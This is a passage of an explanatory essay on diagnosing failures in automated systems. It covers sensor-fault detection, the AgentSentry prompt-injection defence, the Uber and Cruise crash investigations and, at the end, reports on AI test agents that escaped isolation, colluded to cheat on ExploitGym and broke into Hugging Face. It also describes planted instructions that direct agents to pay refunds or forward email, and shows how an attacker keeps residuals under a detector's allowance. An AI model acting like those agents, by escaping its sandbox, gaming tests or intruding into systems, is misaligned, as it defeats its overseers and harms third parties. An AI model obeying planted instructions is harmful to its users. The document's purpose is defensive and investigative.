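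The agent's log contains none of these records. If the planted text came from an outside website, that site's owner may be the only one who has them.

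## Diagnosis while the agent is still running

By the time an investigator traces a planted review, the refund agent has already paid. Online analysis, which happens during the run, can sometimes stop the payment if it produces a diagnosis before the bad decision takes effect. An alarm alone is not enough, because an operator who knows only that something is wrong can do little except stop the agent. A diagnosis identifies the faulty part, such as one sensor or one web page, so that the agent can ignore it and finish the task.

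### Residuals and the cumulative-sum test

Engineers developed this kind of diagnosis for machines and call it fault detection and isolation. A program predicts each sensor reading from the machine's last known state and the commands sent to the machine since then. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. Small residuals are normal, because sensors are noisy and the program's model of the machine is imperfect.

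The pattern of residuals indicates which sensor is faulty. Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres a second when an attacker starts transmitting false satellite signals. The satellite receiver now puts the car 1.5 metres from its predicted position, while the wheel-speed sensor and the accelerometer still match their predictions. The receiver is probably at fault. If all three readings had departed from their predictions at once, the model would more likely be at fault, perhaps because the car was skidding.

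A single large residual may be a glitch, so many detectors add up the residuals over time with a cumulative-sum test:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + |*r*(*t*)| − *k*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the residual at sample *t*, *k* is an allowance for normal error, and *S* starts at 0. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when *S* rises above 5. Each residual of 1.5 adds 1 to *S*, so the alarm goes off at the sixth sample. At 10 samples a second, that takes 0.6 seconds, in which the car travels 9 metres.

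A lower threshold triggers the alarm earlier but also causes more false alarms. For example, signals reflecting off a building could make a healthy receiver's readings wrong by 1.5 metres three times in a row, which would raise the sum to 3.

| Alarm when *S* exceeds | Delay in a real attack | Distance travelled | False alarm from the reflections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 s | 4.5 m | Yes |
| 5 | 0.6 s | 9 m | No |
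| 8 | 0.9 s | 13.5 m | No |

An attacker can exploit the allowance by keeping the residuals small. Residuals of 0.6 add only 0.1 per sample, so with a threshold of 5 the alarm takes 5.1 seconds to go off, and the car travels 76.5 metres in that time. Residuals of 0.5 or less never trigger the alarm.

### Steering without the deceived sensors

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes DeLorean, a system for drones and ground robots. Sensor deception means feeding false signals to a sensor, for example by imitating satellite signals or disturbing a gyroscope with sound. Some earlier recovery methods responded to an alarm by ignoring every sensor. In a test of one such method, a drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 because it had no live reading of its height, and it later landed 15 metres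 from its destination. The attack had affected only two of the drone's five types of sensor.

DeLorean tries to ignore only the deceived sensors:

1. In normal operation, it saves the vehicle's estimated position, speed and orientation in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.
2. When a separate detector raises an alarm, DeLorean discards the current window, which the attack may have corrupted, and keeps the one before it.
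3. It checks how far each estimate has jumped between readings. If two successive jumps both exceed a limit, it treats the sensor behind that estimate as deceived. The limit is the median jump in attack-free runs plus three standard deviations.
4. For the deceived sensors, it starts from the last trusted state and uses the vehicle's model and commands to calculate where the vehicle should be now. For the others, it uses live readings.

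The windows are long because the cumulative-sum detector needed about 15 to 18 seconds to detect a slow attack on satellite positioning alone. It needed less than 3.3 seconds when a slow attack affected all the sensors.

Dash and colleagues call the third step causal analysis. They use a factor graph, which splits a large probability calculation into small functions. But each function only checks two jumps against a limit, so the method seems closer to a careful threshold test than to the re-runs that establish a cause.

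DeLorean still worked much better than the alternatives. On simulated vehicles, it correctly identified the deceived sensors in 95% of cases, compared with 56% to 63% for three methods based on residuals. In 20 windy flights without an attack, it wrongly diagnosed an attack in one, while the other methods did so in three or four. The next table compares DeLorean's recovery on simulated vehicles with recovery by the method that ignores every sensor. A mission succeeded if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

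| Types of sensor attacked | Success, ignoring all | Success, DeLorean | Added time, ignoring all | Added time, DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

When the attack reaches every sensor, the two methods do the same thing, so the diagnosis adds nothing.

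Dash and colleagues also tested DeLorean on three real drones and a real ground rover. These completed 92.5% of their missions under attack and never crashed, and the overall recovery rate was 93%. DeLorean added 5.5% to 9.2% to the processor's work and used about half a megabyte of memory. It increased battery use by 14% to 22% under attack, because the recovery manoeuvres and delays kept the motors running longer.

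The attacks were simpler than real ones, since Dash and colleagues added false values in software instead of transmitting false signals. They also assumed that nothing stood in the vehicle's path. In one simulated flight, a slowly growing error went unnoticed for a whole window, corrupted the saved data and moved the drone 3.28 metres off course. DeLorean still recovered, but an error of that size could cause a crash next to a building.

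### Corrective feedback for language-model agents

No equation predicts what a language-model agent should do next, so there is no simple residual to calculate. Most tools use another model to judge the agent's steps. *AgentDebug* presents a framework that looks for the error that caused the later ones, then gives the agent feedback on how to correct it. If the refund agent had relied on an outdated policy file, for instance, the useful feedback would be to check the file's date, because a comment on the payment would address only a consequence of that error.

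The project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, describes its benchmark of 200 labelled failures. Half come from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and the rest from GAIA and WebShop, a simulated online shop. AgentDebug's step accuracy was 17% higher than the strongest alternative's, and its accuracy on the complete diagnosis was 24% higher. Its feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%.

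AgentDebug is only partly an online method. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups it with AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' tool, as a method that analyses recorded runs. Zhu, Ye and colleagues make the sequence explicit in *AgentDebugX*, a later toolkit: detect the failure, attribute it, recover and run again. This suits a household simulation, where a second attempt takes only time and computing, but a second attempt by the refund agent would not bring back the 400 euros.

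To step in earlier, a controller needs an estimate of whether the run can still succeed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restart a failed run from its intermediate steps and estimate the chance of success from each one. If the chance falls from 60% to 50% after the agent's first mistake and to almost nothing four steps later, the controller has four steps to act. The paper defines the point of no return as the step after which success is no longer realistic.

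They built these curves for 107 failed runs by two software-repair agents and compared them with the mistakes marked by four language-model judges. The marks were a poor guide for a controller. Judges from different model families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. In two sets of 10 successful runs, the newest judges marked mistakes in 8 runs of one set and all 10 of the other. A controller that stepped in at every marked mistake would interrupt nearly every run that was going to succeed anyway. The curves are a better guide, but they require many restarts, so they are more useful for testing a live monitor than for running one.

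### Diagnosing prompt injection during a run

A few restarts may be affordable when the question is narrower. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use them to find out whether an agent's next action depends on planted text. The method they describe pauses the agent each time a tool returns something. For a refund agent that has just read a review with a planted instruction, it would work like this:

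1. The agent proposes to pay 400 euros, and AgentSentry holds the payment.
2. It runs the model again with the customer's request replaced by a question about whether the review tries to control the agent. The model quotes the planted sentence and gives the action it calls for.
3. AgentSentry deletes that sentence and runs the model twice more, once with the customer's request and once with the question.
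4. If the payment disappears from both runs, AgentSentry concludes that the sentence was behind it. The agent then continues with the cleaned review.

None of the re-runs carries out a tool call. The main score is a but-for test:

*L* = *p*(*a* | original text) − *p*(*a* | cleaned text)

where *a* is the proposed action and the customer's request stays the same. Zhang and colleagues ran each version once with the model's randomness turned off, so *L* is 1 if the action disappears and 0 if it doesn't. Two further rules look for a gradual shift over three tool results and for a planted action that the agent proposes only later.

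In one test, a user asked for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry told the agent to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. The re-runs exposed the planted instruction after the first two tool results, but AgentSentry didn't intervene because the agent was still working on the lunch appointment. After the third result, the agent proposed to read the unread email. When AgentSentry cleaned the entry, the agent no longer proposed this and went on to book the lunch.

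Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on three models, using 949 attacks from AgentDojo on each, and no attack succeeded. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 26% to 39%, depending on the model. With AgentSentry, the agents completed the user's task in 72% to 82% of the attacked runs. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2 to 5 of 97 harmless tasks.

The benefit of a diagnosis over an alarm is clearest in a test with 560 attacks. When AgentSentry stopped the run at every alarm, the agent completed 55% of the users' tasks. When AgentSentry removed the planted text and let the agent continue, the agent completed 92%, and no attack succeeded in either case.

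The price is roughly a doubling of time and computing:

| Average per task | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, AgentSentry | Harmless, no defence | Harmless, AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 26.4 s | 50.1 s | 17.1 s | 38.0 s |
| Calls to the model | 4.5 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Tokens | 13,797 | 27,480 | 4,654 | 11,698 |

AgentSentry did less well on harder attacks. In longer runs, where the planted text could take effect many steps after the agent read it, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks specifically against AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, 2 also worked on a defended one, both by supplying a plausible but false recipient. A forged refund policy might get through in the same way.

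### Online and offline analysis compared

| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Events so far, from sources the monitor can read at once | The whole log, the outcome, other people's records, interviews |
| Time | Tenths of a second in a car, seconds to a minute for many software agents | Hours to months |
| Reversibility | Can prevent the harm, but the response may do harm that nobody can undo | Comes after the harm, but investigators can revise their conclusions |
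| Wrong diagnosis | Ignores a healthy sensor or interrupts a sound run | Leads to a useless repair or blames the wrong person |

Offline diagnosis can use new experiments, which a live monitor rarely has time to run. *ProbeAgent* describes testing an explanation by writing a different task that keeps the suspected cause and seeing whether the same agent fails again. For instance, an agent that analysed some data but never exported the result might also fail to export the result of a database search.

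Offline tracing of planted text can also return five suspects for an investigator to sort out, but an online monitor has to act on its first answer. The right response therefore depends partly on what happens if that answer is wrong. Holding a refund for a minute does little harm. A car moving at 15 metres a second can't pause as safely, because braking hard for a false alarm may cause a rear-end collision. Even landing a drone at the first alarm can be unsafe, as Dash and colleagues point out, because it may come down in dangerous terrain or in the attacker's hands.

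False alarms can also outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack and a monitor wrongly intervened in 4% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 40 false alarms for every attack. Operators might stop reading the alerts closely. People can misread alerts even when they look at them, as OpenAI did in 2026. AgentSentry's response is fairly mild, since it removes some text and lets the agent continue, but it can still delete information that a harmless task needs.

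### Recording the live diagnosis

Once a monitor can change what an agent does, the monitor's verdict can be a cause of the outcome. If DeLorean wrongly rejects a healthy altitude sensor and the drone hits a roof, the raw readings will look correct and won't explain the collision. An investigator also needs DeLorean's verdict, the calculated altitude that replaced the reading, and the time of the switch.

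Live tools may discard evidence that an investigator needs. DeLorean throws away the current window of data after an alarm, which makes sense for steering because the data may be false. A separate recorder should still keep the data, because they show when the attack began and how it developed. AgentSentry's log needs both the original and the cleaned text. An investigator who had only the cleaned text would find no trace of the attack. If the log kept only the original, it would look as if the agent had resisted the attack by itself.

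AgentRx (Barke et al.) reports the broken rule along with its diagnosis, so a person can check the reasoning. A cumulative-sum test could usefully do the same by reporting the residuals, the sum, the allowance, the threshold and the software version with its verdict.

The log should include the monitor's sum even when the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose the car with the false satellite signals crashes after half a second. The sum has reached exactly 5, which is not above the threshold, so a log of alarms would be empty. A log of the sum would show 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and an engineer could see that the monitor was working but its threshold was too high to trigger an alarm before the crash.

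Such records helped Zhang and colleagues explain why AgentSentry missed some attacks in their trial on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that run on a user's own computer. The monitor raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacked runs, and they examined what it had done at each stage of the other seven. In four, it had found no planted passage to remove. In two, the scores had stayed below the alarm threshold, and in one, the model's output had varied between runs. The first four call for a better search for planted text. A lower threshold might catch the next two, but it would also raise more false alarms.

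## Official investigations of automated-vehicle crashes

Besides reading the log, crash investigators can inspect the car, measure the road, interview witnesses and ask the company for its internal documents. Two well-documented cases show what each kind of evidence adds. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the street.

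*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) covers the Tempe crash. Like other safety investigators, the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told the authorities. Cruise paid for both reports, but they are part of the official record because it filed them with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024).

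In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Arnold and Perren (2022) propose a clearer division of labour for Britain. The police would look for offences by people, a regulator would check whether the vehicle met the safety claims on which it was approved, and an independent body would look for lessons without assigning blame. But they expect the manufacturer to do most of the regulator's analysis of causes, which would leave the regulator dependent on the company it was checking.

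### Securing and combining the records

Investigators need a copy of the data before anyone can overwrite or edit it. In San Francisco, the police let Cruise take the robotaxi back to its premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video of the crash, so Cruise made the first full copy of the log. If the car had already sent a hash of its log to an outside party, others could have checked that copy for changes.

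Investigators then have to put records from different clocks on one timeline. Quinn Emanuel converted some of Cruise's records from universal time to Pacific time. Exponent timed every event relative to the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian, to a hundredth of a second for events within two seconds of contact. In the Tempe case, the NTSB compared the car's movements in Uber's log with those recorded by Volvo's built-in control modules, and the two records matched. However, the NTSB could not tell whether Uber's software had already started to slow the car when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact, because of a slight communication delay.

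To explain a timeline, investigators also need to understand how the software works. Exponent relied on diagrams of Cruise's software, documents about its responses to collisions, and interviews with its engineers. Exponent's list of evidence doesn't include the source code, and it acknowledged it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

### What Uber's software detected

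The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 driving itself at about 71 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. It was dark, but the street had lights. The pedestrian was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the car's sensor data, from which the investigators built this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
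|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
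| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected the pedestrian early but never determined that she was crossing the road. It normally predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assigned no goal to objects classified as unknown and predicted that they would stay still.

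A correct classification might not have been enough either, because the software did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted this from the woman's movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that steering could no longer avoid her and that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such an emergency, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. The software did not warn the operator when this delay began.

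When it ended, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late to prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel, and the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The one-second delay only partly explains the speed of the impact. Uber had also limited how quickly deceleration could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that, without the delay, braking under this limit would have reduced the impact speed only to between 50 and 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second. Under that limit, the impact speed would have been roughly 36 km/h.

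### What the operator was doing

Uber's driving log did not show why the operator reacted so late. She told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

A camera inside the car had filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip. She looked down in that direction for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her streaming accounts showed that a television programme was playing throughout the trip. No single record shows her watching the programme, because the camera could not see the phone's screen, but together the records leave little doubt that she was. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

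Video was much less reliable for deciding what an attentive driver could have seen. NTSB investigators who visited the street at the same hour could see much better than the forward-facing camera had. The pedestrian appears in the camera's recording only about 2 seconds before the impact, so someone who relied on it might conclude that nobody could have stopped in time.

Four nights after the crash, a police officer in similar dark clothes stood with a bicycle at several points along the pedestrian's path. A second officer, driving the same car, could see the first officer from 194 metres away. An ordinary driver would probably not have noticed the pedestrian from that far, because the second officer was driving at only 8 km/h and knew to look for someone.

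The NTSB's main calculation doesn't depend on that distance. It starts 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car came out of a bend 74 metres from the pedestrian. Drivers don't usually look outside their lane in a bend, so even an attentive one might not have seen her sooner. The NTSB estimated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. This estimate looks cautious, because at the braking rate the police measured on that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, which would have left the driver about 2.6 seconds to brake.

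### What might have prevented the Tempe crash

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems switched on. It ran 20 simulations with different pedestrian speeds and directions, because the video did not show these exactly. The car avoided her in 17 runs without the driver's help, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested the same model on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed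 significantly, so the simulation's result seems plausible.

Uber ran a second simulation using its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked early enough to avoid her. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, expected some pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks, and no longer held back emergency braking. The simulation suggests that these changes together would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show whether any one of them would have been enough. Uber could have tested this by rerunning the old software with one change at a time.

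### From the driving software to the company

The NTSB asked why Uber had let experimental software depend on one person's attention. A developer might have stopped after finding the discarded tracking history, because that is a specific fault that can be repaired.

Uber's operating records contained part of the answer. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber knew about this hazard and trained operators to deal with it, but its software did not account for it.

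Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars about five months before the crash. Uber had simplified the task of recording unusual events, and it could run more cars with one operator in each. The remaining operator had to watch the road and occasionally use the tablet. People are very bad at monitoring a system that rarely fails, a problem called automation complacency. The operator in this crash had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

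The cabin cameras could have revealed her behaviour before anyone was hurt, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators from these checks who had broken the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. Uber also had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

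The NTSB's formal conclusion was that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed the contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture.
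- The pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department.

This wording puts the operator first and doesn't mention the changing classifications, although the NTSB discusses them at length in its findings. The but-for test alone can't explain that order, because an attentive operator, Volvo's emergency braking or Uber's later software would each probably have prevented the crash.

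The NTSB made six recommendations. Five were for better scrutiny of companies that test automated vehicles on public roads, and the sixth was for Uber to finish introducing a safety management system. None concerned the software's ability to recognise pedestrians or the conduct of an individual operator. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a recurrence, because Uber had already repaired the software and another company's test car might fail in a different way.

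### Why the Cruise robotaxi moved on

In the San Francisco crash, the robotaxi had no operator on board. It was driving next to a Nissan with a human driver when a pedestrian crossed ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. Exponent determined her movements mainly from video and the robotaxi's actions from its own data. Time zero in the timeline is the moment the robotaxi touched her.

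| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The robotaxi's software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
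| 5.8 | It detects a fault and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for the last time |

Between the two stops, the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres and reached 12 km/h. Its software had detected the collision but identified the wrong point of impact on the car. The software located impacts using its record of where nearby objects had been just before. The pedestrian was lying on the road, where the laser scanners detected only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the robotaxi instead of in front of it.

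That mistake determined what the robotaxi did next. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop.

The pedestrian's legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car the whole time. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. It finally stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a vehicle fault.

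Exponent said the root cause of the second movement was that the robotaxi mistook the crash for a side collision, and it called the map error a contributing factor. But by its own account, correcting either mistake should have kept the robotaxi where it was. Both mistakes therefore pass the but-for test, and Exponent doesn't explain why it labeled them differently. Its published conclusions also don't mention a re-run with the map or the collision type corrected, which would have directly tested the explanation.

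The error in the pedestrian's position affected what happened after the collision, but Exponent ruled out the software's trouble classifying her as a cause. Cruise's software had intermittently lost its classification of her, much as Uber's had, but it would have responded in the same way to a collision with any object that wasn't a vehicle.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and that braking to a stop takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Even the fastest driver in this range would have needed 3.1 seconds to stop, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two collisions.

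The margin is narrow and depends on the reaction time. Exponent also cites research in which most drivers react within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead. A driver who reacted that quickly to the Nissan's collision could have stopped in time. The longer figure is reasonable for a collision in the next lane at night, but using it makes the conclusion a judgement about typical drivers, which nobody could make from the log alone.

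The conclusion about the software is harder to follow. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided all contact if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand. Yet it also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. That impact came more than 2 seconds before the braking deadline, which is more time than a computer needs to react. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for how such a collision might affect the robotaxi's lane. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter that lane as a contributing factor.

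Outsiders can't easily resolve such questions. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that the public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Exponent says it relied on data from Cruise and can't guarantee that they were complete. This reliance is more of a concern for the finding that a human driver would also have hit the pedestrian than for the findings about the misjudged collision and the faulty map, since those reflect badly on Cruise.

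### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Cruise had the 14-second video within minutes of the crash. It showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Early news reports had wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision, and the company's leaders concentrated on correcting those reports.

Cruise was already receiving better evidence. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood along the robotaxi's path, and these were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A full 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify employees until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the other data from the car. Before that, at 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had examined data from the remote assistance centre told colleagues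 in a group chat that the car had moved on with the pedestrian underneath.

By 12:16 a.m., Cruise's communications staff had drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. They did not yet know that this was wrong. By morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some of the people about to brief the authorities.

That day Cruise met the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), among others. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video without explaining it. Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise did send NHTSA the full video within hours, and it discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport departments. It never told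 the media about the dragging, and kept giving them an incomplete account after it had the full video.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and it blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But it did not interview the regulators, and records that would have settled important points did not exist. The firm could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown to the DMV. The incident database recorded which employees had opened it, but not which photographs they had looked at.

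The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged in a public statement that one stated reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at the first meeting. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

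Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000 to settle allegations of a cover-up that could have led to a fine of $1.5 million. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. That admission went further than anything Quinn Emanuel had concluded from the company's documents and employees.

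### Which conclusions rested on logs

The table compares the main conclusions in the two cases. Its last column shows whether anyone tested what would have happened under different conditions.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarding her earlier positions | Software log, explanation of the design | Simulation with later software that had several changes |
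| Uber's operator was looking at her phone | Cabin video, streaming records, tablet log | None needed |
| An attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash | Visit to the scene, police tests, research on drivers | Calculation |
| Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash | Technical data, video | Simulation and test-track runs |
| Uber supervised its operators badly | Company records, interviews | None |
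| Cruise's software mistook a frontal collision for a side collision | Software log, video | None in the published conclusions |
| A human driver would probably also have hit the pedestrian in San Francisco | Video, research on reaction times | Calculation |
| Cruise failed to tell regulators about the dragging | Emails, chat messages, interviews | None needed |

Investigators needed the logs to find out what the software had detected and when. Standard event data recorders would not have stored the faulty prediction in Tempe or the misjudgment of the collision in San Francisco.

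Investigators needed more than vehicle logs to draw conclusions about the two companies, because most of the relevant decisions were made long before the drive or after it. No vehicle log could show why Uber had removed its second operator or what Cruise's staff had said in a meeting. These conclusions are also the hardest to test, because investigators can simulate a car with different brakes but not a year at Uber with a proper safety department. The NTSB's claim that a poor safety culture contributed to the Uber crash is therefore a judgement, though the unwatched recordings and the missing safety plan support it well.

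### What a few crashes can't show

These investigations explain two crashes in detail but provide little evidence of how often such causes occur. Authorities choose cases because someone died, the public is alarmed or a company may have broken the law. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which its software was driving. In 33 of them, unlike in the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind.

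One crash also doesn't give a useful estimate of the crash rate. If we treat the Tempe crash as one event in 50,000 trips along that route, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 2 million trips to one in 9,000. Even this range probably overstates the risk, because the route attracted attention only after the crash. Cruise's description of the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving has the same problem.

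US authorities have also investigated Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, because its cars illegally passed stopped school buses and because one of them struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The school-bus cases raise a different selection problem, because passing a bus usually causes no collision. The car may not record it as an unusual event, and the authorities may hear only about violations that a bus camera recorded or a witness saw.

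Arnold and Perren suggest that an independent British body should at first investigate every collision involving a highly automated vehicle, and later look for patterns across cases. This would remove much of the bias towards spectacular crashes, but it would still leave out harmless errors, which are recorded in the logs of ordinary trips. Uber, for example, could have searched its recordings for every pedestrian who crossed away from a crosswalk and counted how often the software changed its classification of the person and lost track of where they were going.

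## Incident reports on software agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each reconstructed the intrusion from different records. The three groups agree on most of the events but not on what the agents were looking for.

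### How two companies found they had the same case

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the test in an environment designed to isolate the agents from the internet. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

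Many agents had tasks they couldn't solve. They found ways to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet, and hundreds of them began working together on ways to cheat. On 10 July they found Hugging Face login credentials that people had exposed online. Over the next three days they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to copy private data and source code.

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July and attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system. OpenAI found its link to the intrusion four days later, while investigating an alert about its own network. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. During its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account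 and the name of an OpenAI server.

### Three sets of records

Hugging Face worked from logs on a sandbox, a rented computing environment that the agents had used as a base. Its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed. The company published the timeline on 27 July, with times to the minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

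OpenAI had its own network logs, the agents' transcripts and the records of how it trained the models. Its list of key events begins in April, well before Hugging Face noticed anything.

The outside researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

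| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Logs on the sandbox | Network logs, transcripts, training records | Transcripts, agents' messages |
| Period | 9–13 July | April to July | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Evidence of the agents' reasoning | Inferred from actions | Reasoning text | Reasoning text |
| Main motive reported | Stealing test solutions | Finding or stealing solutions | Learning how the scoring program worked |

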